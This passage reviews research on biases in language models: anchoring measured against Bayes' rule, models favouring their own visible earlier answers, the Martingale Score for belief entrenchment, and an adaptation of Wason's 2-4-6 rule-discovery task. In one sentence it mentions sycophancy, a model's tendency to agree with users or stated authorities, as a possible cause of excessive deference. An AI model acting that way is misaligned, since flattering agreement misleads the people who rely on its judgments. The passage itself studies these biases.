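It can also be hard to tell from a model's answers whether it should have used a number or ignored it. When Bose tested gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 for every persona, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. On questions about invented quantities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose's figure for people is about 0.49.

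The anchor was the only information in the prompt about the invented quantity, and Bose accepts that using it may have been rational, even though an index of 1 looks like extreme anchoring.

Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Suppose that a reasoner's uncertainty about a quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that the errors of a source follow one with standard deviation e. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the reasoner's own estimate and the source's number, and the number should get the weight

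**w = s² / (s² + e²)**

If the source's number is 900 higher, the best estimate rises by 900w, so an ideal reasoner's anchoring index equals the weight w. A reasoner as uncertain as the source should have an index of 0.5, and one half as uncertain as the source should have an index of 0.2. A random number carries no information about the quantity, so it should get no weight.

| What the reasoner knows | Ideal index, random number | Ideal index, reliable source |
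|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 0 | 0 |
| A rough range | 0 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Almost nothing | 0 | Close to 1 |

Bose's two results match the top and bottom of the right-hand column. We would expect both from a model that reasons well and takes the anchor to be informative, but also from one that repeats any number it sees unless it already has an answer. In 3 to 4% of the invented questions, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger, so it doesn't always repeat the number.

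Bose suggests that the model lacks the middle range found in people, in which they know something about a quantity but still rely partly on the anchor. The experiment cannot show this, because none of its questions were designed to test partial knowledge. Bose proposes using questions with graded knowledge but has not run this test. One could, for example, ask a model for many estimates without an anchor and sort the questions by how much its estimates vary. The index should then rise as the model becomes less certain if the anchor comes from a reliable source, but stay at 0 if the anchor is a random number.

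Owusu and colleagues summarise work by Owusu and Feldman (2026) suggesting that confidence does affect susceptibility to anchors. Models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, and were still susceptible when they were accurate but had low confidence. The formula predicts this for an informative number, because s measures a reasoner's uncertainty rather than its error. But low confidence is no reason to move toward an irrelevant number, so the result supports the rational explanation only if the model had some reason to think the number was relevant.

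### The same number from two sources

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) varied the stated source of the anchors. The experiment used 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. For a true value of 900, the anchors were 1,350 and 600. In one condition, the prompt described the anchors as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other it attributed the same numbers to a "reliable reference source".

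Jhang calculated a logarithmic anchoring index for each condition, then subtracted the index for the random generator from the index for the reliable source to get the model's selectivity. A model with an index of 0.6 for the reliable source and 0.1 for the random generator would have a selectivity of 0.5. A model that followed both equally would have a selectivity of 0, however strongly it followed them.

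The random numbers affected some models much more than others. Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, had an average index of about 0.95, so its estimates were nearly as far apart as the random anchors. The average was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B, and it was also small for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and rose to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120B.

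The low scores of the stronger models are hard to interpret, because a model that knows the answer can ignore both kinds of anchor. Jhang screened for this on practice questions and therefore dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for gpt-6.1-sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A selectivity of 0 could likewise come from a model that knows the answer or from one that cannot tell a good source from a bad one. The comparison would work best on questions that a model can only partly answer. Even then, selectivity would not measure accuracy, because the "reliable" source in this experiment is always wrong by a factor of 1.5.

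### Rational accounts of human anchoring

Lieder and colleagues explain anchoring in people by assuming that adjusting an estimate takes effort. Suppose someone starts at 1,000, would settle on 200 after unlimited thought, and halves the remaining distance with each adjustment. The estimates are 600, 400, 300, 250 and so on. Each adjustment takes the same effort but improves the estimate less than the one before, so at some point it is rational to stop, even though the estimate is still too close to the anchor.

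This account doesn't transfer easily to a model that answers immediately. The models in these experiments pass each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed number of layers, so they cannot save effort by stopping early. A model that writes out its reasoning is a closer match, and for such a model the account predicts that more reasoning will reduce anchoring. The reasoning models in SynAnchors did have the lowest indices, but they also differed from the others in size and training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared different amounts of reasoning and found that none of them reduced anchoring. An instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt lowered it slightly, but not significantly. The account may fit agents better, because each further check requires a tool call.

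Another explanation is that people assume a questioner's number is relevant. This can't fully explain anchoring in people, because Tversky and Kahneman's participants were influenced by the number even though they watched the wheel spin to produce it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) also describes an experiment by Englich and colleagues (2006) in which legal professionals threw two dice themselves, and their sentencing decisions still moved toward the result.

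Models could learn the same assumption from text, where a number in a question is usually relevant to the answer. If so, obviously irrelevant numbers should influence them less. In SynAnchors, GPT-4o was anchored on 37% of the two-step questions and 13% of those with an unrelated number. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two percentages are based on different criteria.

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tested models that score images, and found that the wording around a number changed how much it affected the scores but never removed the effect. The effect was generally weakest when the number was presented as other people's opinion. Other people's opinions are usually some evidence, so that wording should have had one of the strongest effects if the models were responding to relevance.

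Openly random numbers provide a clearer test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* stated the sum of two dice before a fixed shoplifting case and asked a model called Jev to choose the sentence. Jev's average sentence changed with the sum, even though it had answered all nine of the paper's trick questions correctly 500 times out of 500. This would count as anchoring only if higher sums also led to higher sentences. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 does have a direction, and assuming that the questioner's number was relevant cannot justify that result, because the prompt had said the numbers came from an unrelated random generator.

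## Changes of belief compared with Bayes' rule

The anchors in the last group of experiments came from outside the model. In a long task, though, much of an agent's input is its own earlier output, because each new call to the model usually includes its previous answers. If those answers make the model more confident than its evidence justifies, the agent will be slow to correct an early mistake. To test for this with Bayes' rule, researchers need to know the model's starting confidence and the strength of the new evidence.

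### A first answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues ran such a test at Google DeepMind (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025). A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then saw the question again, with advice presented as coming from another language model, and gave a final answer. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could decide what it recommended.

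The model could see its first answer in half of the trials, and "xx" replaced that answer in the other half. The adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The prompt also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, and described 50% as chance. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with downloadable weights, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

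A model's only memory of the first turn is the text in its context, so hiding its first answer gives a matched control. Psychologists can't use this control with people, who remember what they have just said.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it. Kumaran and colleagues call this tendency to keep a visible answer choice-supportive bias, a term from human psychology for favouring an option because one has already chosen it.

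Some of the changes in the hidden trials came from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the advice. The trials with a hidden answer and no advice measure this randomness. The published averages imply that Gemma switched answers in at most about one in eight of them. GPT-4o switched in 35.2% of them, but in only 0.7% of the no-advice trials where its first answer was visible. Seeing that answer mostly stopped GPT-4o from drawing a new one at random when there was no advice, and this is not obviously a fault.

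Averaged over all kinds of advice, the gap between hidden and visible answers was about 17 percentage points for the larger Gemma 3 27B, 15 for GPT-4o and 24 for OpenAI's o1-preview. A small DeepSeek model could not use the advice sensibly, switching its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

To check whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer without rereading the question, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own answers. So its second answer did depend on the question, at least when the right answer was obvious. It could still have copied the visible answer on harder questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

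Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the text. Gemma still changed its answer less often when its first answer was shown (17.2% of trials) than when it was not (33.2%).

### How far advice should move a belief

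To work out how many answers the model should have changed, rather than just how many it did, Kumaran and colleagues needed its confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two options. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them until confidence roughly matched accuracy on 40,000 separate questions.

An ideal observer combines this confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy. Write p for the confidence in the first answer and a for the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, then

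**new odds on the first answer = p / (1 − p) × (1 − a) / a**

Suppose the model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The starting odds are 3 to 1. The adviser disagrees with a correct answer 30% of the time and with a wrong one 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 3/7. The new odds are 9 to 7, or about 56%, so the model should keep its answer but with much less confidence. If the adviser agrees instead, the odds rise to 7 to 1, or 87.5%.

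In this example, the ideal observer loses 19 percentage points of confidence when the adviser disagrees and gains 12.5 when the adviser agrees. A larger reaction to disagreement is therefore not evidence of bias by itself, and detecting bias requires comparing the observed changes with the ideal ones.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer after opposing advice, and 1.095 times as much after supporting advice. At the first ratio, opposing advice would lower a confidence of 0.75 to about 0.27 instead of the correct 0.56, and the model would switch to an answer it should still have thought less likely. The ratios for opposing advice were 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

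These ratios are less reliable than they look because the researchers divided the observed change by the ideal change in each trial. When a model is 99% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, the ideal change is half a percentage point, so even a small observed change gives a very large ratio.

The confidence level at which Gemma switched is better evidence. If an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, an ideal reasoner should switch only when its own confidence is below 60%. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched half the time at 92% confidence for such an adviser, and at 96% confidence for an adviser with 70% accuracy. It even switched half the time at 77% confidence when the stated accuracy was 50%, which the prompt had described as chance. This comparison uses only the initial confidence, which the researchers had checked, and the answers.

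The next table gives the average difference between Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. A positive number means Gemma was too confident.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Supporting | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, the visible answer raised the model's confidence too much and the advice lowered it too much. In Gemma 3 27B these errors cancelled almost exactly, leaving a difference of +0.01. An experiment with only that condition would have suggested that the model updates its beliefs nearly perfectly.

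The figures for GPT-4o need more caution because its confidence was already 0.15 too low when it had neither advice nor a visible answer. About half of its 0.31 shortfall after opposing advice may therefore come from the format of the second prompt.

The ideal observer also assumes that the two models make mistakes independently, although according to the prompt the adviser had trained on the same dataset. Models that share training data may share errors, and if they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

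Kumaran and colleagues report no confirmation bias, because Gemma did not give extra weight to supporting advice. This holds only for trials in which Gemma's first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, confidence was mostly above 0.9 already and had little room to rise. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may make models defer too much to criticism. But sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user or another stated authority, would usually make the model overrate agreement too, and would not explain why it is less likely to change its answer when that answer is visible.

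### Whether an earlier answer is evidence

Gemma had the same question and the same stored knowledge both times, so its first answer could help only by averaging out some randomness in how it worked out the second. Trusting an earlier answer may be reasonable for an agent that has lost part of its record.

This help could justify raising a confidence of 0.75 to at most 0.90. That limit assumes that Gemma's first answer is a completely independent opinion with Gemma's accuracy of about 75%. The first answer is far from independent, so the justified increase is much smaller than 0.15. Gemma's average excess was larger, at 0.21, which would take the confidence to 0.96.

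When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, the gap disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If Gemma had been treating visible answers as evidence, seeing another model's answer should also have made it less likely to change the answer, perhaps by a larger amount, since another model is less likely to make the same mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from a drive for self-consistency.

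However, this prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was "unknown", while the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own accuracy. A reasoner that thinks it is usually right therefore has some reason to treat the two answers differently. A better control would state the same accuracy for both models.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) came closer to this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed a model a multiple-choice question with an answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Across six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers measured it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

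The researchers put each of the four options for every question in the model's turn, as if the model had chosen it, so most of these answers were wrong. The models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

A total above 100% is not necessarily incoherent, even though only one option can be correct, because the researchers asked about each option in a separate conversation, and each transcript showed a different option as the model's answer. A model that is right 70% of the time and treats the transcript as genuine could reasonably report 70% confidence in each conversation, for a total of 280% across four options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that the model assumes it would not have given an answer without being confident in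 it. This assumption led to bad estimates because the transcript was false. In an agent's ordinary run, the transcript is usually genuine, so the same assumption would do less harm.

### Choices that colour later judgments

An earlier choice may also change how a model describes the options. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a memory test designed for people. A model chose between two options in each of five pairs, where each option had ten good and bad features. It then had to say which option each feature belonged to. The list of features was still in its context, so it did not have to answer from memory.

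Most of the 17 models attributed good features more accurately when the features belonged to the option the model had chosen. The GPT models also tended to attribute bad features to the chosen option, which suggests that they associated that option with features in general rather than remembering it as better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family.

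In the second test, which did not depend on recall, one agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics that a program had assigned at random. A second agent learned of the decision and interpreted the neutral characteristics. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral characteristics unfavourably on average, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. The 284 people who took the same test averaged 2.11 for chosen candidates and −2.17 for rejected ones, a wider gap than many of the models showed.

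In one comparison, the researchers changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you". The chosen candidate's average score rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the rejected candidate's fell from −1.6 to −2.3. The reported statistical tests compare chosen with rejected candidates under each wording, but do not test whether the gap between them grew when "by you" was added.

The hiring decisions were assigned at random, so the chosen candidates' neutral characteristics were no better on average, and the decision clearly caused the difference. Whether this is an error depends on how the agent understood its task. An agent that has just read about a hiring decision may take a request to interpret a candidate's characteristics as one to explain the decision. It would then be acting as an advocate, which Nickerson does not count as confirmation bias.

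### Updates that nobody should be able to predict

Kumaran and colleagues could calculate the correct change of belief because they had invented an adviser with a stated accuracy. Most of what an agent reads has no stated accuracy. Nobody can say exactly how much a paragraph of argument should change one's mind about an election, for example. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that doesn't need this information. The test relies on a consequence of Bayes' rule, which is that a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind.

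The adviser with 70% accuracy shows why. Before the adviser answers, a model with 75% confidence can work out what might happen:

| Adviser's answer | Probability | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.875 |
| Disagrees | 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.40 | 0.5625 |

The average confidence afterwards is 0.60 × 0.875 + 0.40 × 0.5625, which is 0.75 again. Agreement is more likely than disagreement but changes the model's confidence by less, and the two effects cancel.

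Under Bayes' rule, the average later belief equals the current belief for any kind of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis and D a possible next observation. The average later belief is the sum of P(D) × P(H given D) over all possible observations. Each term equals P(H and D), and these add up to P(H), the current belief. Someone who expects, on average, to be more confident tomorrow should therefore already be more confident today. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected later value equals its current value a martingale.

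Over many questions, then, the size and direction of a rational reasoner's updates should not depend on where it started. He and colleagues test this with a regression, which fits a straight line to the data:

**update = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error**

Here the update is the later belief minus the earlier one. The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. Bayes' rule predicts a score of 0. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than low beliefs. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment and use it to measure confirmation bias.

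A score of 0.04 is small for a single step. Beliefs of 80% and 20% differ by 60 percentage points, so their average updates would differ by 0.04 × 60, or 2.4 points. If beliefs of 50% don't change on average, 80% rises to an average of 81.2% and 20% falls to 18.8%. But the scores in the study are per reasoning step, and the effect can accumulate. Ten steps with the same slope would raise 80% to about 94%.

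The slope alone doesn't show that beliefs become more extreme, because the change also depends on β₀. With a slope of 0.04 and a β₀ of −0.05, a belief of 80% would fall by 1.8 percentage points and a belief of 20% by 4.2. The score would be positive even though the 80% belief had moved closer to 50%.

### Scores for forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events from prediction websites, judged opinions posted to the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper after reading its abstract and reviews. They either wrote out their reasoning before answering, known as a chain of thought, or debated a copy of themselves. Each model was tested under three conditions: no system prompt, a prompt urging critical thinking, and a prompt telling it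 to argue only for its existing belief.

Of the 54 scores for chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 were positive. He and colleagues report averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. The average for paper reviews matches the individual paper-review scores only if one ignores the minus signs. With the signs kept, the average is about 0.057, which is closer to the forecasting average than the published 0.086 is.

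All three negative scores came from paper reviews under the prompt to argue only for the existing belief. If the score measures entrenchment, that prompt should have produced some of the highest values. It raised the score in five of six models on forecasting, but in only three of six on ChangeMyView. On paper reviews and ChangeMyView, either the models did not follow the instruction or the score measures something besides entrenchment.

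The researchers also measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of 0 went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with one slightly above it. So the less entrenched forecasters did barely better than always answering 50%, and the more entrenched ones did slightly worse.

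This link supports the method, because it suggests that the predictable updates made forecasts worse. But it is a correlation across combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method. The researchers controlled for several other explanations, but another factor could still cause both a high slope and a high Brier score. They did not find the same link in paper reviews, which they attribute to the randomness of acceptance decisions.

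### Other causes of a positive score

A Bayesian reasoner expects its own updates to average to zero. Across a set of real questions, they will do so only if its starting beliefs are well calibrated, so that things it considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. A model that starts out too cautious will get a positive score by becoming more accurate.

Suppose a model's knowledge justifies 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the others, but it first states 70% and 30%. After some reasoning, it gives the correct 80% and 20%. Its updates are +10 points from 70% and −10 points from 30%, so the slope is 20/40, or 0.5. First statements that were only about one point too cautious would produce a slope of 0.04. Many pieces of written reasoning open with a noncommittal sentence, so overcautious first statements are a serious alternative explanation.

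He and colleagues report that reasoning tended to move beliefs slightly closer to the truth. That would fit initial beliefs that were too cautious, but the study used the absolute difference between belief and outcome, which exaggerating can reduce. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who correctly says 70% is off by 0.42 on average, while one who always says 100% is off by only 0.30. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the first forecaster, at 0.21 against 0.30. Comparing Brier scores before and after reasoning on the same questions would show more directly whether the updates were corrections or overconfidence.

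Errors in measuring the first belief have the opposite effect. The update is the later belief minus the prior, so if the measured prior is five points too high by chance, the measured update is five points too low. High priors then seem to fall and low ones seem to rise. If chance errors made up 4% of the variation in the measured priors, a perfectly rational model would score about −0.04. The true slopes could therefore be larger than the published ones. These errors also make the debate results for forecasting hard to interpret, since 12 of the 18 scores were negative but none significantly so.

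The errors may not have been independent from step to step, though, because the researchers gave GPT-4o the question and the whole list of reasoning steps together. To measure belief, they asked it to fill in a probability before the first step and after each step, giving its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The score therefore describes how GPT-4o's opinion changes as it reads another model's reasoning. A persuasive but one-sided text could entrench GPT-4o's belief whatever the other model's own probabilities were.

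GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with those of three other models (correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78) and with those of two people who rated about 20 problems each (0.88 and 0.72). The raters therefore broadly agreed about which beliefs were high and which were low. This agreement is only weak evidence that a slope of 0.04 is accurate, because the slope depends on small changes between steps that all of the models might misread in the same way.

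It is also unclear whether Bayes' rule applies here at all. The rule describes how an observation changes a belief, but a model writing a chain of thought observes nothing new. In the paper reviews, it had all the arguments before it began. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no reason to change its mind. A limited one can learn by thinking, as people do when they check a sum, but it still seems irrational for it to expect to end up surer than it is now. Applying the rule to a limited reasoner, however, extends it beyond the case the derivation covers. In their study, He and colleagues examined only internal reasoning, and they suggest adding a search for outside evidence.

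### Repeats with newer models and incoming data

The models in the two main studies date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores may not describe current models. He and colleagues tested only one model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, DeepSeek R1, and it was significantly less entrenched than the others.

Some later studies do not use a judge. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible, and read its probabilities for the options directly. If the model's beliefs were a martingale, the average probabilities would stay the same from one answer to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers put five answers from separate runs into the prompt, most of the drift disappeared.

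Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's past answers are evidence of its uncertainty. Five identical answers indicate low uncertainty, and five mixed ones indicate high uncertainty. If so, seeing several earlier answers can give the model useful evidence, but a single one, as in the experiment with Gemma, doesn't show how often the model would have answered differently.

Other experiments supply real evidence step by step. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a 2026 paper on Bayesian inference by agents, gives an agent and a Bayesian calculation the same stated prior probabilities and the same experimental results. Because the prior is fixed, researchers don't need to measure it, which avoids two of the problems with the Martingale Score.

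In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models proposed batches of experiments and received the results, while the researchers tracked the models' beliefs through both their statements and their choice of experiments. On every dataset, all the models reacted more strongly to new data than a rational Bayesian would, which is the reverse of entrenchment. Their stated beliefs matched their choices well, so the overreaction was not limited to how they described their beliefs.

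The contrast resembles the behaviour of Gemma, which was too confident after seeing its own answer and overreacted to information from elsewhere. An agent might therefore become entrenched while it reasons alone and overreact when a tool returns a result. This is only a conjecture, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. Measuring the same agent's beliefs before and after each tool call could test it.

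The length of a run may also matter. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' changes of belief during games with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. The two roughly matched at first, but the match worsened as the games went on, a decline that a two-turn experiment would miss. The models' updates also became smaller, which is reasonable when later moves reveal less, but this does not justify the growing mismatch with Bayes' rule.

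## Finding a hidden number rule

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the evidence the model saw. Agents usually have to find their own, and an agent that looks only for evidence likely to support its belief may never discover that the belief is wrong. Psychologists have studied this biased search since 1960 with a game in which players guess the rule that three numbers follow. The game suits language models because every guess and test appears in the decision trace.

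### Wason's task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, or triples, with a reason for choosing each one, and Wason told them whether each triple fit. He told them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

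Six students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. One of the 22 tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told that each triple fit, and announced that the rule was to add two each time. But all four triples also fit Wason's rule, which required only that the numbers increase, so they could not show which rule was correct. One of the six successful students also started with even numbers in equal steps, but then tried 6-4-2, which did not fit, and 8-54-98, which did. Because 8-54-98 fit, the rule could not require equal steps.

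For each student, Wason calculated the ratio of triples that were incompatible with the student's stated reasons to triples that were compatible with them. It averaged 1.79 among the six students whose first rule was right and 0.24 among the 22 whose first rule was wrong. The six also tested more triples before announcing a rule, an average of 8 compared with 3.7 for the 22.

After being told that their rule was wrong, three students restated it in different words, apparently thinking that it was a new one.

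### The game as a test for models

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task for language models. Each run begins with a triple that fits the hidden rule and continues for 45 turns. In each turn, the model states its current guess at the rule, proposes a triple, and learns whether the triple fits. Unlike Wason's students, it never learns whether its guess at the rule is right.

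The test set has 16 hidden rules in four groups, and every starting triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Each group has five triples, and each triple is used once with each of the four rules as the hidden rule, for a total of 80 runs per model.

A program computes the ratio from the trace as follows:

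1. Take the guess the model stated just before a test, such as "the second and third numbers are equal".
2. Have a second language model turn the guess into a short Python function, in this case one that checks whether `b == c`.
3. Run the function on the triple the model proposed. If it returns true, the test is compatible with the guess. Otherwise, it is incompatible.
4. Add up the tests of each kind over all 80 runs, stopping at the first correct guess in the runs that the model solves, and divide the incompatible total by the compatible total.

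A person checked 200 of these classifications and agreed with 197. The stated guess is less certain to be what the model "believes". When the researchers had Qwen3-8B state its guess again from the same point in a run, the new guess agreed with the original 82% of the time.

The paper prints two short example runs in which the hidden rule is "all even" and the starting triple is 12, −36, −36.

| Run | Current guess | Test | Fits the hidden rule? | Fits the guess? |
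|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Second and third are equal | 2, 4, 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Failed | Second and third are equal | 4, 6, 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Successful | Second and third are equal | 2, 4, 6 | Yes | No |
| Successful | All three are even | 2, 4, 5 | No | No |

In the failed run, both tests are compatible with the model's guess, and the model keeps it. In the successful run, which uses one of the modified prompts described below, the model starts with the same wrong guess but tests 2, 4, 6, a triple that does not fit that guess. The triple fits the hidden rule, so the guess must be wrong, and the model's next guess is correct. The last test is also incompatible with the current guess, but it does not count toward the ratio because it comes after the correct guess.

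### Success and the ratio

Jhaveri and colleagues report results for eleven models. They count three Qwen3 models twice because they ran each with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. With the plain prompt, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven models proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72.

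Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, and this correlation was significant both with and without thinking mode. But when the same model was compared with and without thinking, it tended to succeed less often in the mode where its ratio was higher.

| Model | Success, no thinking | Success, thinking | Ratio, no thinking | Ratio, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
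| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking made all three models more successful and lowered all three ratios. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that thinking did not help by reducing confirmation bias.

This is partly because models without thinking mode often solved the task before testing anything. Qwen3-32B's first guess was correct in 18 of its 26 solved runs, and GPT-4o's in all nine. How the models tested their guesses cannot have affected those 27 runs.

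The ratio is also weighted toward failed runs, because a failed run contributes all 45 of its tests. For Qwen3-32B with thinking, about 85% of the tests come from the 47 runs it failed. Comparing solved and failed runs of the same model avoids this problem. The ratio was higher in solved runs for four of the six models with thinking mode (0.66 compared with 0.31 for QwQ-32B, for instance) and lower for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

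### Two prompts that encourage other tests

The researchers tried two instructions that psychologists had developed to help people with Wason's task. The Dual-Goal version calls triples that fit the hidden rule DAX and all others MED, and the model has to state a rule for each. When the model tests a triple, the answer is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to pick a feature of an example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether that triple fits the hidden rule.

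The paper's main result is that these prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the results for the six models in thinking mode, averaged over both prompts. Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%, and neither prompt changed the ratio significantly.

In thinking mode, the ratio rose along with success. Qwen3-32B went from a ratio of 0.14 and 41% success to 0.54 and 61% with Think-in-Opposites, and to 0.77 and 60% with Dual-Goal. This is better evidence than the correlation between models because the model and the hidden rules stay the same, but it does not show that the extra incompatible tests caused the extra successes. The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to test triples that contradict its idea, so a higher ratio partly shows that the model followed the instruction. The prompt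 also explains how to tell a relevant feature from an irrelevant one, which could improve success by itself.

Most models also wrote more under the new prompts, so longer reasoning might explain some of the gain. It cannot explain all of it, because QwQ-32B wrote less with Think-in-Opposites and its success rate still rose from 50% to 59%.

The Dual-Goal result is harder to describe as a cure for confirmation bias. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) discusses an earlier experiment in which people did much better at Wason's task with the DAX and MED labels, though they proposed even fewer triples that they expected not to be DAX. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for examples of each. A triple proposed as an example of MED is a confirming test of the MED rule, but the ratio counts it as incompatible with the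 DAX rule.

### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test this way without a special prompt. They collected 72,000 test turns from a model given the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then fine-tuned a model to produce the same turns from the plain prompt. They trained only on turns where the model proposes a triple, not on those where it states a guess.

When Qwen3-32B learned from its own prompted runs, its success rate with the plain prompt rose from 41% to 64%, slightly above its 61% with the special prompt. Its ratio rose only to 0.33, compared with 0.54 with the special prompt. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 21% to 35% when it learned from its own runs, a gain just short of statistical significance, and to 59% when it learned from the larger model's runs.

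The test rules differed from the training rules, but many were similar. The training set included "ascending", "all even" and "all end with 6", and the test set included "descending", "all odd" and "all end with 1". Two other tasks are a better test of how far the habit transfers.

The first was the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children. Some objects, the "blickets", turn on a machine according to a hidden rule, such as "any blicket is enough" or "all of them must be present". The model chooses which objects to place on the machine and has to identify the blickets and the rule. Training on number rules raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 77%. For Qwen3-8B, the change from 32% to 34% was not significant.

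The second was competition mathematics, where a model got up to five more attempts after being told that its answer was wrong. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, raised its final accuracy from 33% to 60% on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and from 30% to 40% on a harder set called BeyondAIME. Qwen3-32B's gains were small and not significant.

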